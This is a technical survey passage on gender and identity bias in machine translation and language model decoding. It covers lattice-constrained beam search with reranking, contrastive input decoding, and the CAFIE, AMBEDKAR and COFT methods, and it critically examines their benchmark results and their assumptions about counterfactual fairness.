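Translation can produce a bias that no list of words or phrases would catch. "El médico" and "la médica" are both ordinary Spanish for "the doctor", and either is wrong only when it doesn't fit the person's gender. English shows a person's gender mainly in pronouns. Spanish, German and Hebrew also show it in most nouns for people and in many of the words that go with them, so a system that translates "That physician is funny" into Spanish has to choose a gender that the English doesn't give. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) point out in *ConGA* that Italian requires the same choice even for "I am happy", which becomes "sono contento" or "sono contenta" depending on the speaker's gender.

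The rest of the sentence often settles a person's gender, but translation systems still get it wrong. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) gave "That physician is a funny lady!" to four commercial systems. All four used the masculine Spanish noun "médico" and then called the same person "dama" or "mujer". One wrongly gendered noun can also make later words wrong. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne's German system translated "the developer" in "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty" as the masculine "den Entwickler", and then translated "she" as "er" ("he").

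### How search favours the more common gender

Part of the problem comes from the decoder. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared beam search with plain sampling for German to English. Sampling recovered 35 percent of the uses of "she" and 33 percent of the uses of "her" in the human reference translations, while beam search recovered only 4 and 2 percent. Beam search did better than sampling on masculine pronouns and never replaced one with a feminine pronoun.

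The size of that gap should be read with some caution because the two decoders used models with different amounts of training. Beam search gives much better translations, so Roberts and colleagues matched the BLEU scores by stopping the beam-search model's training after a third of one pass through the data. A model trained so briefly has probably learned little about when to write "she", whatever the decoder.

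Their fully trained models were biased in the same direction, though. Beam search and low sampling temperatures shifted the output toward whichever gender was more common in the training data. In German that was the feminine, because "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you". So search amplifies the majority form, which is usually but not always the masculine.

Beam width seems to matter much less. On sentences that contradict a job stereotype, such as one about a female mechanic, Renduchintala and colleagues measured 44.2 percent accuracy in Spanish with a beam of 5 and 44.9 percent with greedy decoding. In German, the figures were 39.7 and 39.2 percent. Sampling isn't a practical alternative, since Roberts and colleagues' fully trained model scored 14 BLEU points lower with sampling than with search.

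### Two passes through the same model

Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, keep beam search but run it twice, the second time over nothing except regendered versions of the first result. They don't change the model. For a sentence about a doctor, the steps are:

1. An ordinary beam search with a beam of 4 translates the sentence, and the program keeps the most probable result. Suppose it contains "el médico".
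2. The program looks up each word of this translation in a gender inflection transducer. This works like a table that maps every word to itself and to its other gendered forms. "El" gives "el" and "la", and "médico" gives "médico" and "médica".
3. The program joins these options into a lattice, a network in which each path from start to end is one version of the translation. Two words with two forms each make 2 × 2 = 4 paths: "el médico", "el médica", "la médico" and "la médica".
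4. The same model runs a second beam search, which can extend a partial translation only along a path in the lattice. The result is a new n-best list.
5. A reranker finds the pronoun in the English sentence and the person it refers to, then checks the gender of the words for that person in each candidate. A candidate gets a point for each word that agrees with the pronoun. The highest score wins, and the model's probability breaks ties.

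If ŷ is the first translation and P(ŷ) is the set of paths in its lattice, the second search looks for

y* = argmax p(y | x), over y in P(ŷ)

This is a hard constraint, because the search can only return text in the lattice. But it doesn't determine which gender is right. Two of the four paths are ungrammatical, and the method relies on the model to give those a low probability.

In a made-up example, the model gives "el médico" a probability of 0.70, "la médica" 0.20, "la médico" 0.06 and "el médica" 0.04. The second search on its own returns "el médico" again. If the English pronoun is "her" and the program matches "doctor" to the Spanish noun only, "la médica" and "el médica" get one point each, and "la médica" wins the tie.

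The number of paths through a lattice grows quickly. "El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe" ("The secretary was angry with the boss") has five words with two forms each, so its lattice has 32 paths. Only four of them are grammatical, one for each combination of a male or female secretary and a male or female boss.

The transducer needs no translated text, only a large vocabulary list and a program that analyses word forms. For Hebrew, Saunders and colleagues used fixed rules. They took the lattice from Saunders and Byrne's 2020 work, which used a separate model for the second search. Saunders and Byrne had briefly retrained that model on 388 sentences of the form "The engineer finished her work", with equal numbers of men and women.

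A second model adds work, but it can also correct translations from a closed system, because building the lattice requires only the finished translation. When Saunders and Byrne applied this method to SYSTRAN's German output, accuracy rose from 48.6 to 78.4 percent.

### Results on WinoMT

Saunders and colleagues tested the two-pass method on WinoMT, where a pronoun always shows the gender of one person in the sentence. In the "oracle" condition, they gave the reranker that person's identity and correct gender. In the "inferred" condition, the reranker used the language model RoBERTa, tuned to identify whom a pronoun refers to. The table gives the percentage of sentences translated with the correct gender.

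| Beam | Lattice constraint | Reranking | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | no | none | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| 4 | yes | none | 59.1 | 48.3 | 47.4 |
| 4 | no | oracle | 66.5 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| 4 | yes | oracle | 77.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| 4 | yes | inferred | 76.4 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| 20 | no | oracle | 74.3 | 63.5 | 59.3 |
| 20 | yes | oracle | 84.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| 20 | yes | inferred | 81.8 | 63.5 | 62.8 |

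The constraint alone doesn't help, because a model that scored the wrong gender higher in the first pass does so again in the second. Reranking alone helps a little, but an ordinary n-best list often doesn't contain the right form. For "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend", all four ordinary German candidates had a male broker, "der Makler". The lattice search put "die Maklerin" in third place, so a reranker that could identify the correct gender could select it.

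In Spanish and Hebrew, a wider beam helped more than the lattice did. In Spanish, reranking an ordinary beam of 20 gave 63.5 percent, compared with 55.7 percent from the lattice with a beam of 4. One likely reason is that the transducer also changes the gender of words for things. In a German example about a labourer who wants a job, none of the four lattice candidates changed the gender of either person. They differed instead in the articles for "job" and "application", most of which were ungrammatical. A wider beam leaves more room for useful variants, although the largest gain came between beams of 4 and 8, and gains shrank after 12.

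With a beam of 20 and no outside help, the full method raised accuracy over the ordinary beam of 4 by about 22 points in German and 15 to 16 in Spanish and Hebrew. The gap between masculine and feminine referents (ΔG) fell from 18.6 to −2.6 in German, from 38.4 to 10.9 in Spanish and from 21.1 to 6.2 in Hebrew. BLEU barely changed, going from 42.7 to 42.6 in German and from 27.5 to 27.8 in Spanish, and staying at 23.8 in Hebrew. The method also beat Saunders and Byrne's retrained model, which scored 79.6 percent in German, 62.1 in Spanish and 52.8 in Hebrew when Saunders and colleagues reran it with the same beam and without reranking.

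These results are good for a method that leaves the model alone, but WinoMT suits it unusually well. The reranker selects candidates by automatic word alignment and grammatical analysis, which is also how WinoMT grades them, so some errors in those tools will cancel out. Saunders and colleagues also used a publicly available version of RoBERTa tuned on puzzles much like WinoMT's sentences, and pronouns in ordinary text may be harder. The steady BLEU scores come from general text in which gender seldom matters, so they mostly show that the method does little harm there. (The developers of NeuroLogic, the logic-based decoder mentioned earlier, also tested it on WinoMT.)

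The method relies on beam search, which *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) still describes as common practice in translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that beam search gave large language models consistently better translations than sampling but was much slower. Some researchers avoid this slowdown, as in *The power of Prompts* (2024), which used greedy decoding for every model.

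### When the sentence doesn't give the gender

"The doctor had been busy" has no pronoun for the reranker to use, so every candidate scores zero. The model's probability then breaks the tie, and the result is likely to be "el médico" again. The same happens with the second person in a WinoMT sentence, such as the nurse whom the doctor asks for help.

That default is still strongly masculine. Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they" and translated the sentences into Italian. Among the translations whose gender their tools could detect, 85 percent of Llama 2's and 75 percent of TowerInstruct's were masculine. Basque has no grammatical gender, so translating from it raises the same problem. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* tested several models, including GPT 5, and found that "nurse" was the only occupation that consistently came out mostly feminine across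 several models. "Housekeeper" was the occupation they most consistently made too masculine, although 96.5 percent of housekeepers in the Basque labour market are women.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for ambiguous sentences because they have no single right answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), accuracy on these sentences seemed to rise in Russian, but only because the grammar tool had labelled masculine forms "neutral".

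Reranking by overall quality doesn't solve the problem either, because the quality metrics can be biased. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) studied quality estimation metrics, which are models that score a translation without a human reference. When the English source didn't specify gender, most of the metrics scored masculine versions higher than feminine ones, and gendered versions higher than neutral ones.

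Zaranis and colleagues then used TowerInstruct to generate 50 candidate translations of each ambiguous sentence and chose among them with a quality metric. With greedy decoding, masculine forms led feminine ones by 45.7 points. Choosing with CometKiwi 22 widened the lead to 46.8 points, while the larger CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it to 43.5. Both improved translation quality, so a developer who looked only at quality wouldn't notice their opposite effects on the gender gap.

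*FairQE* (2026) proposes correcting biased scores by having language-model agents write gender-swapped versions of a translation for comparison. It is still unclear how a wider search interacts with this bias, and *When is more search useful?* (2026) leaves the question to future work.

Sometimes the missing information is outside the sentence. Saunders and colleagues describe a news sentence about a politician named Calderon, "who had led polls before election day". Earlier sentences had shown that Calderon was a woman, so the correct German for "who" was "die". But the model gave the masculine "der" a log-probability of −12.3, against −14.6 for "die", making "der" about ten times as likely. When given Calderon's gender, the reranker chose "die".

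This is one example, not a measured success rate. All four candidates also used the wrong German verb for "edged out", because the lattice changes only genders and can't repair other mistakes in the first translation.

Saunders and colleagues call general name lists unreliable for guessing gender, and Rescigno and colleagues told their annotators to treat a name as ambiguous unless it belonged to a well-known person whose gender they could verify. In speech translation, the speaker's gender may be what matters. According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology in Indore built a correction layer for translations into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. It changes masculine verb forms when the speaker is a woman and doesn't require retraining the translation system.

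### Forms beyond masculine and feminine

A transducer can offer only the forms built into it, and existing transducers offer only masculine and feminine. To test whether reranking could handle other forms, Saunders and colleagues ran a simulation on 1,826 WinoMT sentences with "they" or "them". They edited German translations to contain placeholders, so that "der Mitarbeiter" ("the employee") became "DEFNOM MitarbeiterNEND". A program could later replace the placeholders with the article and ending a person prefers. They added one such translation to each list of 20 masculine translations, and the reranker chose it in 92 percent of cases.

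This tests selection, not generation, because the experimenters put the right answer in the list. A real system would have to produce the new form, and the model may give it a very low probability if it was rare in the training text. Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about “em”?*, reported that commercial translation systems fail to handle neopronouns, which are new pronouns such as the German "xier". In *FairTranslate* (2025), four large language models translated the same English sentences into French in three versions, scoring highest on the masculine version and lowest on the gender-inclusive one. More informative prompts helped with inclusive forms but tended to lower the scores for the other two versions.

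Another option is to avoid marking gender, for example by translating "pensioners" into Italian as "le persone in pensione" ("retired people") instead of the masculine "i pensionati". *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) collects professional translations of this kind. The lattice can't include them because they need different words, not just different endings.

### Offering several versions

If the gender isn't specified, the system can show the user more than one translation. *GATE X-E* (2024) considers displaying all-female, all-male and all-neutral versions side by side. This is fairly easy when translating into English, because the rewriting mostly means changing pronouns. It is harder when translating into Spanish, and two versions aren't enough for a sentence about two people. For example, all-masculine and all-feminine translations of "The secretary was angry with the boss" would leave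 out a female secretary with a male boss.

Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, built a system at Apple that lets the user choose a gender for each person separately. With n ambiguous people there are 2ⁿ versions, but the system writes only one translation with the choices built in:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

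It also links the first two choices to "secretary" and the third to "boss", so "el secretario" never appears with "enojada". This removes the 28 ungrammatical paths from the 32 in the lattice.

The lattice is still useful for preparing training data. Garg and colleagues used Saunders and Byrne's version of the search to rewrite existing translations as all-masculine and all-feminine pairs, then trained a translation model on the combined result. Unlike a second beam search, this adds no computation when the system translates a sentence. In Spanish, the trained model offered alternatives for 92 percent of the sentences that needed them, and 94 percent of the sentences given alternatives needed them. It recovered only 66 percent of the gendered phrases in the reference alternatives. Its BLEU score on general text stayed at 26.0.

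Large language models can produce some differently gendered translations from instructions alone. *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) found that LLaMA's gender-specific translations were consistently more accurate than those of NLLB, a dedicated translation model. The method in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) lists each person in the prompt with "he/him" or "she/her". Like the oracle reranker, it requires someone to know each person's gender, but it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so it works through an ordinary chat interface.

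Asking for every alternative is riskier. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test in which ChatGPT had to give all the gendered Italian translations of 50 English sentences. It got 16 completely right. For half of the sentences it left out valid alternatives, all of which contained feminine forms. It also added alternatives that changed the meaning, including one that turned a psychiatrist into a gynaecologist. Current models are probably better at this, but a lattice rules out such changes of meaning because it changes only the gender of the words already in the translation.

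## Comparing next-word probabilities when the identity in the prompt is changed

The translation methods in the last section compare versions of a finished text. A program can also make the comparison one token at a time, while the model is still writing. It runs the model on the original prompt x and on an altered prompt x′, which has another identity ("man" for "woman") or a neutral mask in place of the first. Both runs continue from the same generated text y, so any difference in their predictions must come from the change to the prompt. For each possible next token v, the program calculates

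Δ(v) = p(v | x, y) − p(v | x′, y)

The table gives a small example with made-up probabilities.

| Next token | "The woman worked as a" | "The man worked as a" | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nurse | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.40 |
| teacher | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| doctor | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| clerk | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The comparison requires at least one extra forward pass per token, where a forward pass is a run of the model that produces one set of next-token probabilities. It also requires access to those probabilities.

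### Amplifying the difference to expose bias

Two prompts can have the same most probable continuation even when the rest of their probabilities differ a lot. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, exaggerate such differences so that people can read them. Contrastive Input Decoding (CID) changes the probabilities to

p̃(v) ∝ p(v | x, y) × exp(λΔ(v))

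When λ is 0, CID is the same as ordinary decoding. A larger λ favours words that are more likely with the original prompt than with the altered one. In the example, λ = 5 raises the probability of "nurse" from 0.50 to 0.91 and lowers that of "doctor" from 0.10 to 0.01. CID is designed to make the output more biased, so it is useful for auditing a model but not for generating text that users will read.

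Yona and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "Ahmed, a software developer, failed his interview at a major tech company because he". In one comparison, they paired each of ten common male names from the United States with each of ten from Egypt, for 100 pairs. Raters then judged whether each generated reason was discriminatory, for example because it cited religion, origin or appearance. The models were GPT2-large (2019) and flan-T5-large (2022), each with just under 800 million parameters.

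GPT-2 showed strong bias even with ordinary greedy decoding. Of its 100 reasons for the Egyptian names, 90 were that the man was Muslim and 10 were that he was black. T5 looked much fairer. It usually gave the reason "was too short" for both groups, and raters judged 10 percent of its reasons for the Egyptian names biased. With λ set to 10, that share rose to 45 percent, and the reasons included an "unnatural accent" and an "unresolved legal issue". The share for the American names stayed at zero.

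These percentages depend a lot on what the raters counted as biased. They counted GPT-2's "was too fat" but not T5's "was too short", although both are about appearance. A high λ also produces odd results, such as a peanut allergy for some of the Egyptian names. The wording of the reasons is better evidence than the exact rates. Yona and colleagues also warn against taking a clean result as proof that a model is fair, since an audit covers only the sentences and groups chosen for testing.

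CID can also measure how strongly a change to the prompt affects the output. The measure is the smallest λ at which the two continuations fall below a set level of similarity, and a smaller λ means a stronger effect. By this measure, T5 was quite sensitive even to small changes in spelling and punctuation. An audit should therefore check that swapping an identity has a larger effect than a typo does.

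### Raising the words that another group would get

Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, use the same differences to reduce bias. Their method, CAFIE (Counterfactually Aware Fair Inference), searches the prompt for words on lists about gender, race, religion and profession. It swaps these words to make R altered prompts, runs the model on each, and gives every token a weight:

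W(v) = 1 + tanh(−λΔ(v))

The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1. W therefore ranges from 0, which removes the token, to 2, which doubles its probability. CAFIE averages the weights over the R prompts, counting larger differences slightly more, and mixes the result with the original probabilities:

p_fair(v) = α × W(v) × p(v | x, y) + (1 − α) × p(v | x, y)

In tuning experiments on GPT-2 Large, Banerjee and colleagues got the best balance of fairness and language quality with α at 0.99, using a λ of 1,000. In the example, these settings reverse the stereotype instead of making the two prompts equal. After rescaling, "nurse" has a probability of 0.01 for the woman and 0.39 for the man, while "doctor" has 0.28 for the woman and 0.01 for the man. With λ at 1,000, any difference above about 0.002 pushes W close to 0 or 2. This λ makes more sense for rare words, since a difference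 of 0.0005 between two probabilities gives a moderate W of 0.54.

The main test was StereoSet, which gives a model a context and three possible completions, one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one unrelated. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped completion to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage in which it prefers a relevant completion to the unrelated one, so 100 is ideal.

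| Model | Stereotype score | Language modelling score | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 60.4 → 55.9 | 91.0 → 87.0 | 15.5 → 18.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9 → 58.0 | 91.8 → 87.3 | 14.0 → 16.8 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) | 65.0 → 56.7 | 93.0 → 84.7 | 13.1 → 15.2 |

CAFIE cut the stereotype score's excess over 50 by about half, but it also more than doubled the share of cases in which Pythia preferred an unrelated word, from 7 to 15 percent. Self-Debias, the method from the first section that contrasts the model's predictions with deliberately biased ones, brought Pythia's stereotype score to 59.4 and kept its language modelling score at 89.5.

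Some overcorrection also appears in the real results. CrowS-Pairs is a benchmark of paired sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and an ideal model would again prefer each kind half the time. On the gender pairs, Pythia preferred the more stereotyped sentence 63.4 percent of the time before CAFIE and 43.9 percent after, which is closer to 50 percent but means that it then favored the less stereotyped sentence.

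CAFIE needs R extra forward passes per token, one for each altered prompt. With three gender groups and five racial groups, covering every other combination would take 14 extra passes.

### Choosing the word that changes least

Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025), in *AMBEDKAR*, address religious and caste bias in India. They named the method after B. R. Ambedkar, the architect of the Indian constitution. A draft model proposes its k most probable next tokens, and a second model, the verifier, scores each one in an original and an altered context. They had trained the verifier on 10,000 questions and answers about the constitution's articles on equality. If p and p′ are the verifier's two probabilities for a token and m is their average, the token's divergence is

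D(v) = ½ p log(p/m) + ½ p′ log(p′/m)

D is the token's share of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The decoder picks the candidate with the smallest D. In the example, D is 0 for "teacher", 0.008 for "clerk", 0.048 for "doctor" and 0.073 for "nurse", so the decoder picks "teacher".

This rule ignores how probable a token is. A word with a probability of 0.001 in both contexts would tie with "teacher", and only the draft model's shortlist excludes such words. The paper also gives a softer rule, which subtracts α × D(v) from each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest result. Under that rule, "nurse" would still be chosen unless α were above about 7.

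AMBEDKAR's main experiments change the context, not the identity. The prompts are sentences from Indian news with the religion or caste masked, and the model has to rewrite each one and fill in the blank. The altered prompt keeps the blank and swaps a word near it, such as "violent" for "peaceful". The test is whether the context changes the identity that the model supplies. (Elsewhere the paper describes swapping "Dalit" for "Brahmin" directly.)

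In one example, a person whose identity is masked is contesting an election and feels discriminated against. Without AMBEDKAR, the model made the person a Dalit, or a Brahmin when the prompt said "privileged". With AMBEDKAR, the person became a teacher who recognises that personal identity can influence public engagement. This avoids guessing the person's caste, but it also removes the complaint about discrimination.

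The measure of bias is the identity inference rate, the percentage of masked identities that the model restores correctly. With GPT-2 Large as the draft model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the verifier, the average over six religions fell from 33.6 to 9.3 percent. With OpenHathi-7B, an Indian model, and gpt-oss-20b as its verifier, it fell from 36.8 to 24.0 percent. (The abstract's 26.41-point reduction is larger than either of these.)

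This is hard to call a reduction in bias, because the measure counts correct answers as biased and wrong ones as fair. A model that writes "Muslim" where the article said "Dalit" gets a bias score of zero. One prompt describes the community that traditionally disposed of dead animals under the caste system, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count "Chamar" as a biased answer, though it is a fact about the history of caste discrimination. The measure does detect real prejudice, as when a model completes a claim about natural intelligence with "Brahmins". But a decoder could also improve its score by suppressing correct answers about history.

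The reported losses in quality and speed are small. In a comparison based on GPT-4o, BLEU fell from 32.1 to 31.7 while the bias score fell from 72.5 to 37.4. Generation took 6.29 percent longer per token, which is surprisingly little given that the method adds two verifier passes at every step. The method also occasionally produces awkward phrasing, according to the paper.

Tests with parts of the method removed give mixed evidence on what the altered context adds. On religion, training the verifier reduced the inference rate from 0.75 to 0.58, and the full method reduced it to 0.24. But a version listed as using a different divergence measure and no altered context had a rate of 0.25.

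### Requiring support with and without the identity

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, apply the comparison to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A stereotype in one step can influence the steps after it, even if the final answer looks neutral. COFT, short for Chain of Fair Thought, works as follows:

1. The program masks identity words in the prompt, using a list or an automatic detector. A word with three tokens gets three masks, so the other tokens keep their positions.
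2. The model produces logits z for the original prompt and z′ for the masked one. The program blends them into ẑ = (1 − λ)z + λz′ and converts the result into probabilities p̂.
3. The decoder keeps only the tokens for which both p̂(v) and the masked prompt's probability p′(v) are at least τ.
4. It samples one of these tokens according to p̂ and adds it to both branches. If no token qualifies, it takes the one with the highest p̂.

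Blending the logits is the same as multiplying powers of the two probabilities and rescaling, so p̂ ∝ p^(1−λ) × p′^λ. In most experiments, λ was about 0.6.

In one of the paper's examples, police stop a Latino driver for a broken taillight, and the model is asked who likely received a ticket. "The Latino driver" has a probability of 0.38 with the original prompt, 0.05 with the masked prompt, and 0.12 after blending. COFT rejects the phrase because 0.05 is below the threshold τ, set at 0.06, and answers "the driver" instead.

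The result is sensible, but the low masked probability isn't necessarily evidence of bias. The word "Latino" no longer appears in the masked prompt, so the model is less likely to produce it. The same rule would make it hard to repeat any masked word, including one the answer needs.

In another example, a nurse in the prompt finished rounds "and then he prepared the reports". If the sentence continues with "and", the original prompt leads to a probability of 0.22 for "he" and 0.18 for "they". After blending, the probabilities are 0.13 for "he" and 0.22 for "they", and the COFT version is "they filed their notes". The prompt had already given the nurse's gender, and a male nurse contradicts the stereotype, so COFT made the text less accurate without making it fairer.

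Fayyazi and colleagues tested COFT on six open models from 2023 and 2024. On Llama-2-13B, the rate of biased answers to BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes, fell from 0.27 to 0.14. Toxicity on BOLD, a set of prompts about different demographic groups, fell from 0.123 to 0.079. Blending and filtering each reduced average bias when used alone, and combining them worked best. None of the six bias benchmarks was designed to score written reasoning, so they give only indirect evidence of whether COFT achieves its stated purpose.

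The CrowS-Pairs result is less convincing. The paper reports 100 minus the percentage of stereotyped choices and treats a higher score as better. COFT raised this score from 58.7 to 63.5. But if 50 is ideal, as Banerjee and colleagues assume, the untreated model already favoured the less stereotyped sentences, and COFT moved it further from balance.

Quality barely changed, with accuracy on grade-school maths falling from 47.9 to 47.5 percent and perplexity rising from 15.3 to 15.4. COFT needs one extra forward pass per token, but the hardware can run both branches together, so generation slowed by about 10 percent in the main tests. Elsewhere, the paper gives a range of 10 to 25 percent.

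In a separate comparison on short biographies, Llama-2-7B's bias amplification score fell from 0.42 to 0.11 with COFT and to 0.28 when a language model rewrote the prompt in neutral terms. Accuracy was 83.2 percent with COFT and 82.5 percent with the rewrite. Fayyazi and colleagues accept that such a rewrite may be enough for low-stakes uses.

### What COFT's coverage guarantee promises

The threshold τ comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a limit with a known error rate. For each calibration context, the program takes the true next token v* and calculates a score:

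s = 1 − min(p̂(v*), p′(v*))

The score is high when the true token is improbable in either branch. With n contexts and a chosen error rate a, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 contexts and an error rate of 0.10, that is the 90th score. If that score is 0.94, τ is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06.

The guarantee is that, for a new context, the set C of allowed tokens contains the true next token with a probability of at least 1 − a:

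P(v* ∈ C) ≥ 1 − a

Both branches must use the same vocabulary, the masking rule must be deterministic, and the decoding settings must not change. The new contexts must also be exchangeable with the calibration contexts, which roughly means they look like further random draws from the same pool. Since COFT changes the text that later steps build on, the calibration contexts must come from text COFT generated. Such text has no human-written next word, so someone still has to decide which next word counts as the true one.

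The guarantee is that the filter keeps the right token, not that it removes biased ones, so a filter that allowed the entire vocabulary would satisfy it. If the calibration text is full of stereotypes, the guarantee applies to keeping the stereotyped words. A token can also be probable in both branches because the model is biased even when the prompt gives no identity, for example if it treats an engineer of unspecified gender as a man.

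The coverage guarantee is also only an average over prompts. If coverage is 95 percent on nine tenths of the prompts and 45 percent on the rest, the average is still 90 percent, and the prompts with low coverage could all concern one minority group.

The coverage guarantee also applies only to a single step. For a text of T tokens with an error rate of a per step, the simple lower bound on the probability of getting every step right is 1 − Ta. At an error rate of 0.10, this bound reaches zero after ten tokens, and the experiments allowed 256. Fayyazi and colleagues describe a way to calibrate whole sequences instead, but that would still guarantee coverage, not fairness. Every emitted token comes from the allowed set unless that set is empty, which happened in fewer than 1 percent of steps.

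The exchangeability assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, but the measured effect was modest. Against a target of 90 percent, coverage was 91 percent on familiar prompts, 88 percent after a change of style and 87 percent after a change of topic.

### When identity should make a difference

CAFIE and COFT assume that a person's identity should make little or no difference to the next word. The idea comes from counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. This is a good rule for loan applications and job interviews, where being Muslim, for example, is never an acceptable reason to reject someone.

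Requiring the same answer when the identity changes is a bad rule for many questions of fact. Yona and colleagues give the example of asking what happens if listeria is left untreated in men or in women. Listeria can cause a miscarriage during pregnancy, so a decoder that made the two answers the same would remove a necessary warning or give it to the wrong people. They note that it isn't always clear whether an answer should stay the same.

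CAFIE can also undo correct pronoun agreement. Suppose the model gives "her" a probability of 0.60 and "his" 0.02 after "The woman picked up", and the reverse after "The man picked up". CAFIE's formula, with its published settings, would make "his" more than six times as likely as "her" after "The woman picked up".

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that research on language models has too often treated any difference between groups as unfair. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. Their counterexamples include the US draft, which applies to men but not women, and a synagogue that may prefer a Reform Jew to a Presbyterian as its executive director. They also cite Google Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis, which show how the same assumption can lead a model to misrepresent history.

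They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. If A is the number of correct distinctions and F is the number of distinctions the model drew where there should have been none, the two scores are

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + F)

DiffAware measures whether a model recognises differences between groups when they matter, and CtxtAware measures whether it treats groups differently only in those cases. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on DiffAware. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models from 2024, the more capable ones had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

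Instructions to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said with the instructions that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about asylum, perhaps because the instructions made models less inclined to reject both groups.

Wang and colleagues tested prompts rather than decoders, but a simple calculation suggests that a decoder could cause the same harm. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 when someone asks whether the US draft applies to a woman, and 0.50 when the word "woman" is masked. With λ at 0.6, COFT's blend raises the probability of "yes", the wrong answer, to 0.29. Questions that compare two groups are even harder, because masking both names removes the groups being compared.

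However, half of the new question sets rest on values that people dispute, such as whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose. They also accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination. When they prompted models to pay more attention to group differences, DiffAware could rise but CtxtAware fell, which means the models also drew more distinctions that they shouldn't have. A developer who is screening job applications might reasonably prefer a decoder that ignores identity, even if it sometimes misses differences that matter.

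The questions also have practical limits because they are multiple-choice, half of the sets are explicitly about the United States, and the scores combine race, gender and religion. Still, the factual examples are enough to reject identity-blindness as a general rule. The comparison is best suited to tasks where someone has already decided that identity is irrelevant. COFT has a list of words that the program must not mask, but a person has to write the list, and a word can be irrelevant in one question and essential in the next.

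### Swaps that don't isolate identity

Even where identity should make no difference, changing one word in the prompt may change more than the identity. Replacing "John" with "Ahmed" can suggest a different religion, nationality or first language, and the name may also be rarer in the training text. With λ at 50, T5's output included a misspelled first name among the reasons an Egyptian candidate failed. That could reflect prejudice, or just a sequence of tokens that was rare in training.

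Word lists cause other errors. "Her" corresponds to "him" in some sentences and "his" in others. Some religious words have no direct equivalent. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced these with random religious words, the combined score for fairness and language quality was slightly lower (68.3 instead of 70.0). The score was much lower, at 47.5, when they asked the model to write the altered prompts itself. Banerjee and colleagues' gender lists cover only male and female terms, and they acknowledge that the method treats everyone in a racial group as alike.

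Masking avoids having to choose a replacement, but it can remove meaning the sentence needs. If the program masks "Jewish" in "The Jewish holiday begins at sundown", the reader can't tell which holiday it is. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest exempting such words or adding a hint beside the mask.

Masking can also fail to hide the identity. In "Maria parked. She bought coffee", the word "She" still reveals the gender after the name is hidden. A reference to maternity leave or a women's football team can reveal it too. These proxies, details that reveal a group without naming it, need a separate detector. COFT's results held up when the researchers randomly left 20 percent of the detected words unmasked, but that doesn't test proxies that the detector never recognises.

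When a prompt mentions more than one identity, masking only one of them works poorly. On a version of BBQ that combines gender and race, COFT's bias score was 0.24 when it masked one attribute at a time and 0.11 when it masked both together. Masking both lowered accuracy slightly, from 74.5 to 73.2 percent, and slowed generation by 22 percent, compared with 20 percent for masking one at a time. Running a separate branch for each attribute gave a bias score of 0.13 and slowed generation by 38 percent.

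Sharing the generated text between branches creates a further problem when that text reveals the identity. Suppose the original prompt is "The woman worked as a" and the model continues with "nurse. She". The altered branch then reads "The man worked as a nurse. She", and the model may treat "She" as someone else, such as a patient or his wife. In that case, the next-word probabilities differ because the two branches are describing different people.

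With a mask, by contrast, "she" restores the gender information that was hidden from the masked branch, and COFT doesn't mask the pronoun afterwards. Fayyazi and colleagues point out that the decoder repeats its check at every step, so later disagreement between the branches would still count. But both branches now contain the same pronoun, and if it leads to the same stereotype in both, the check won't detect it.

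## Reranking candidates with safe examples or a fairness judge

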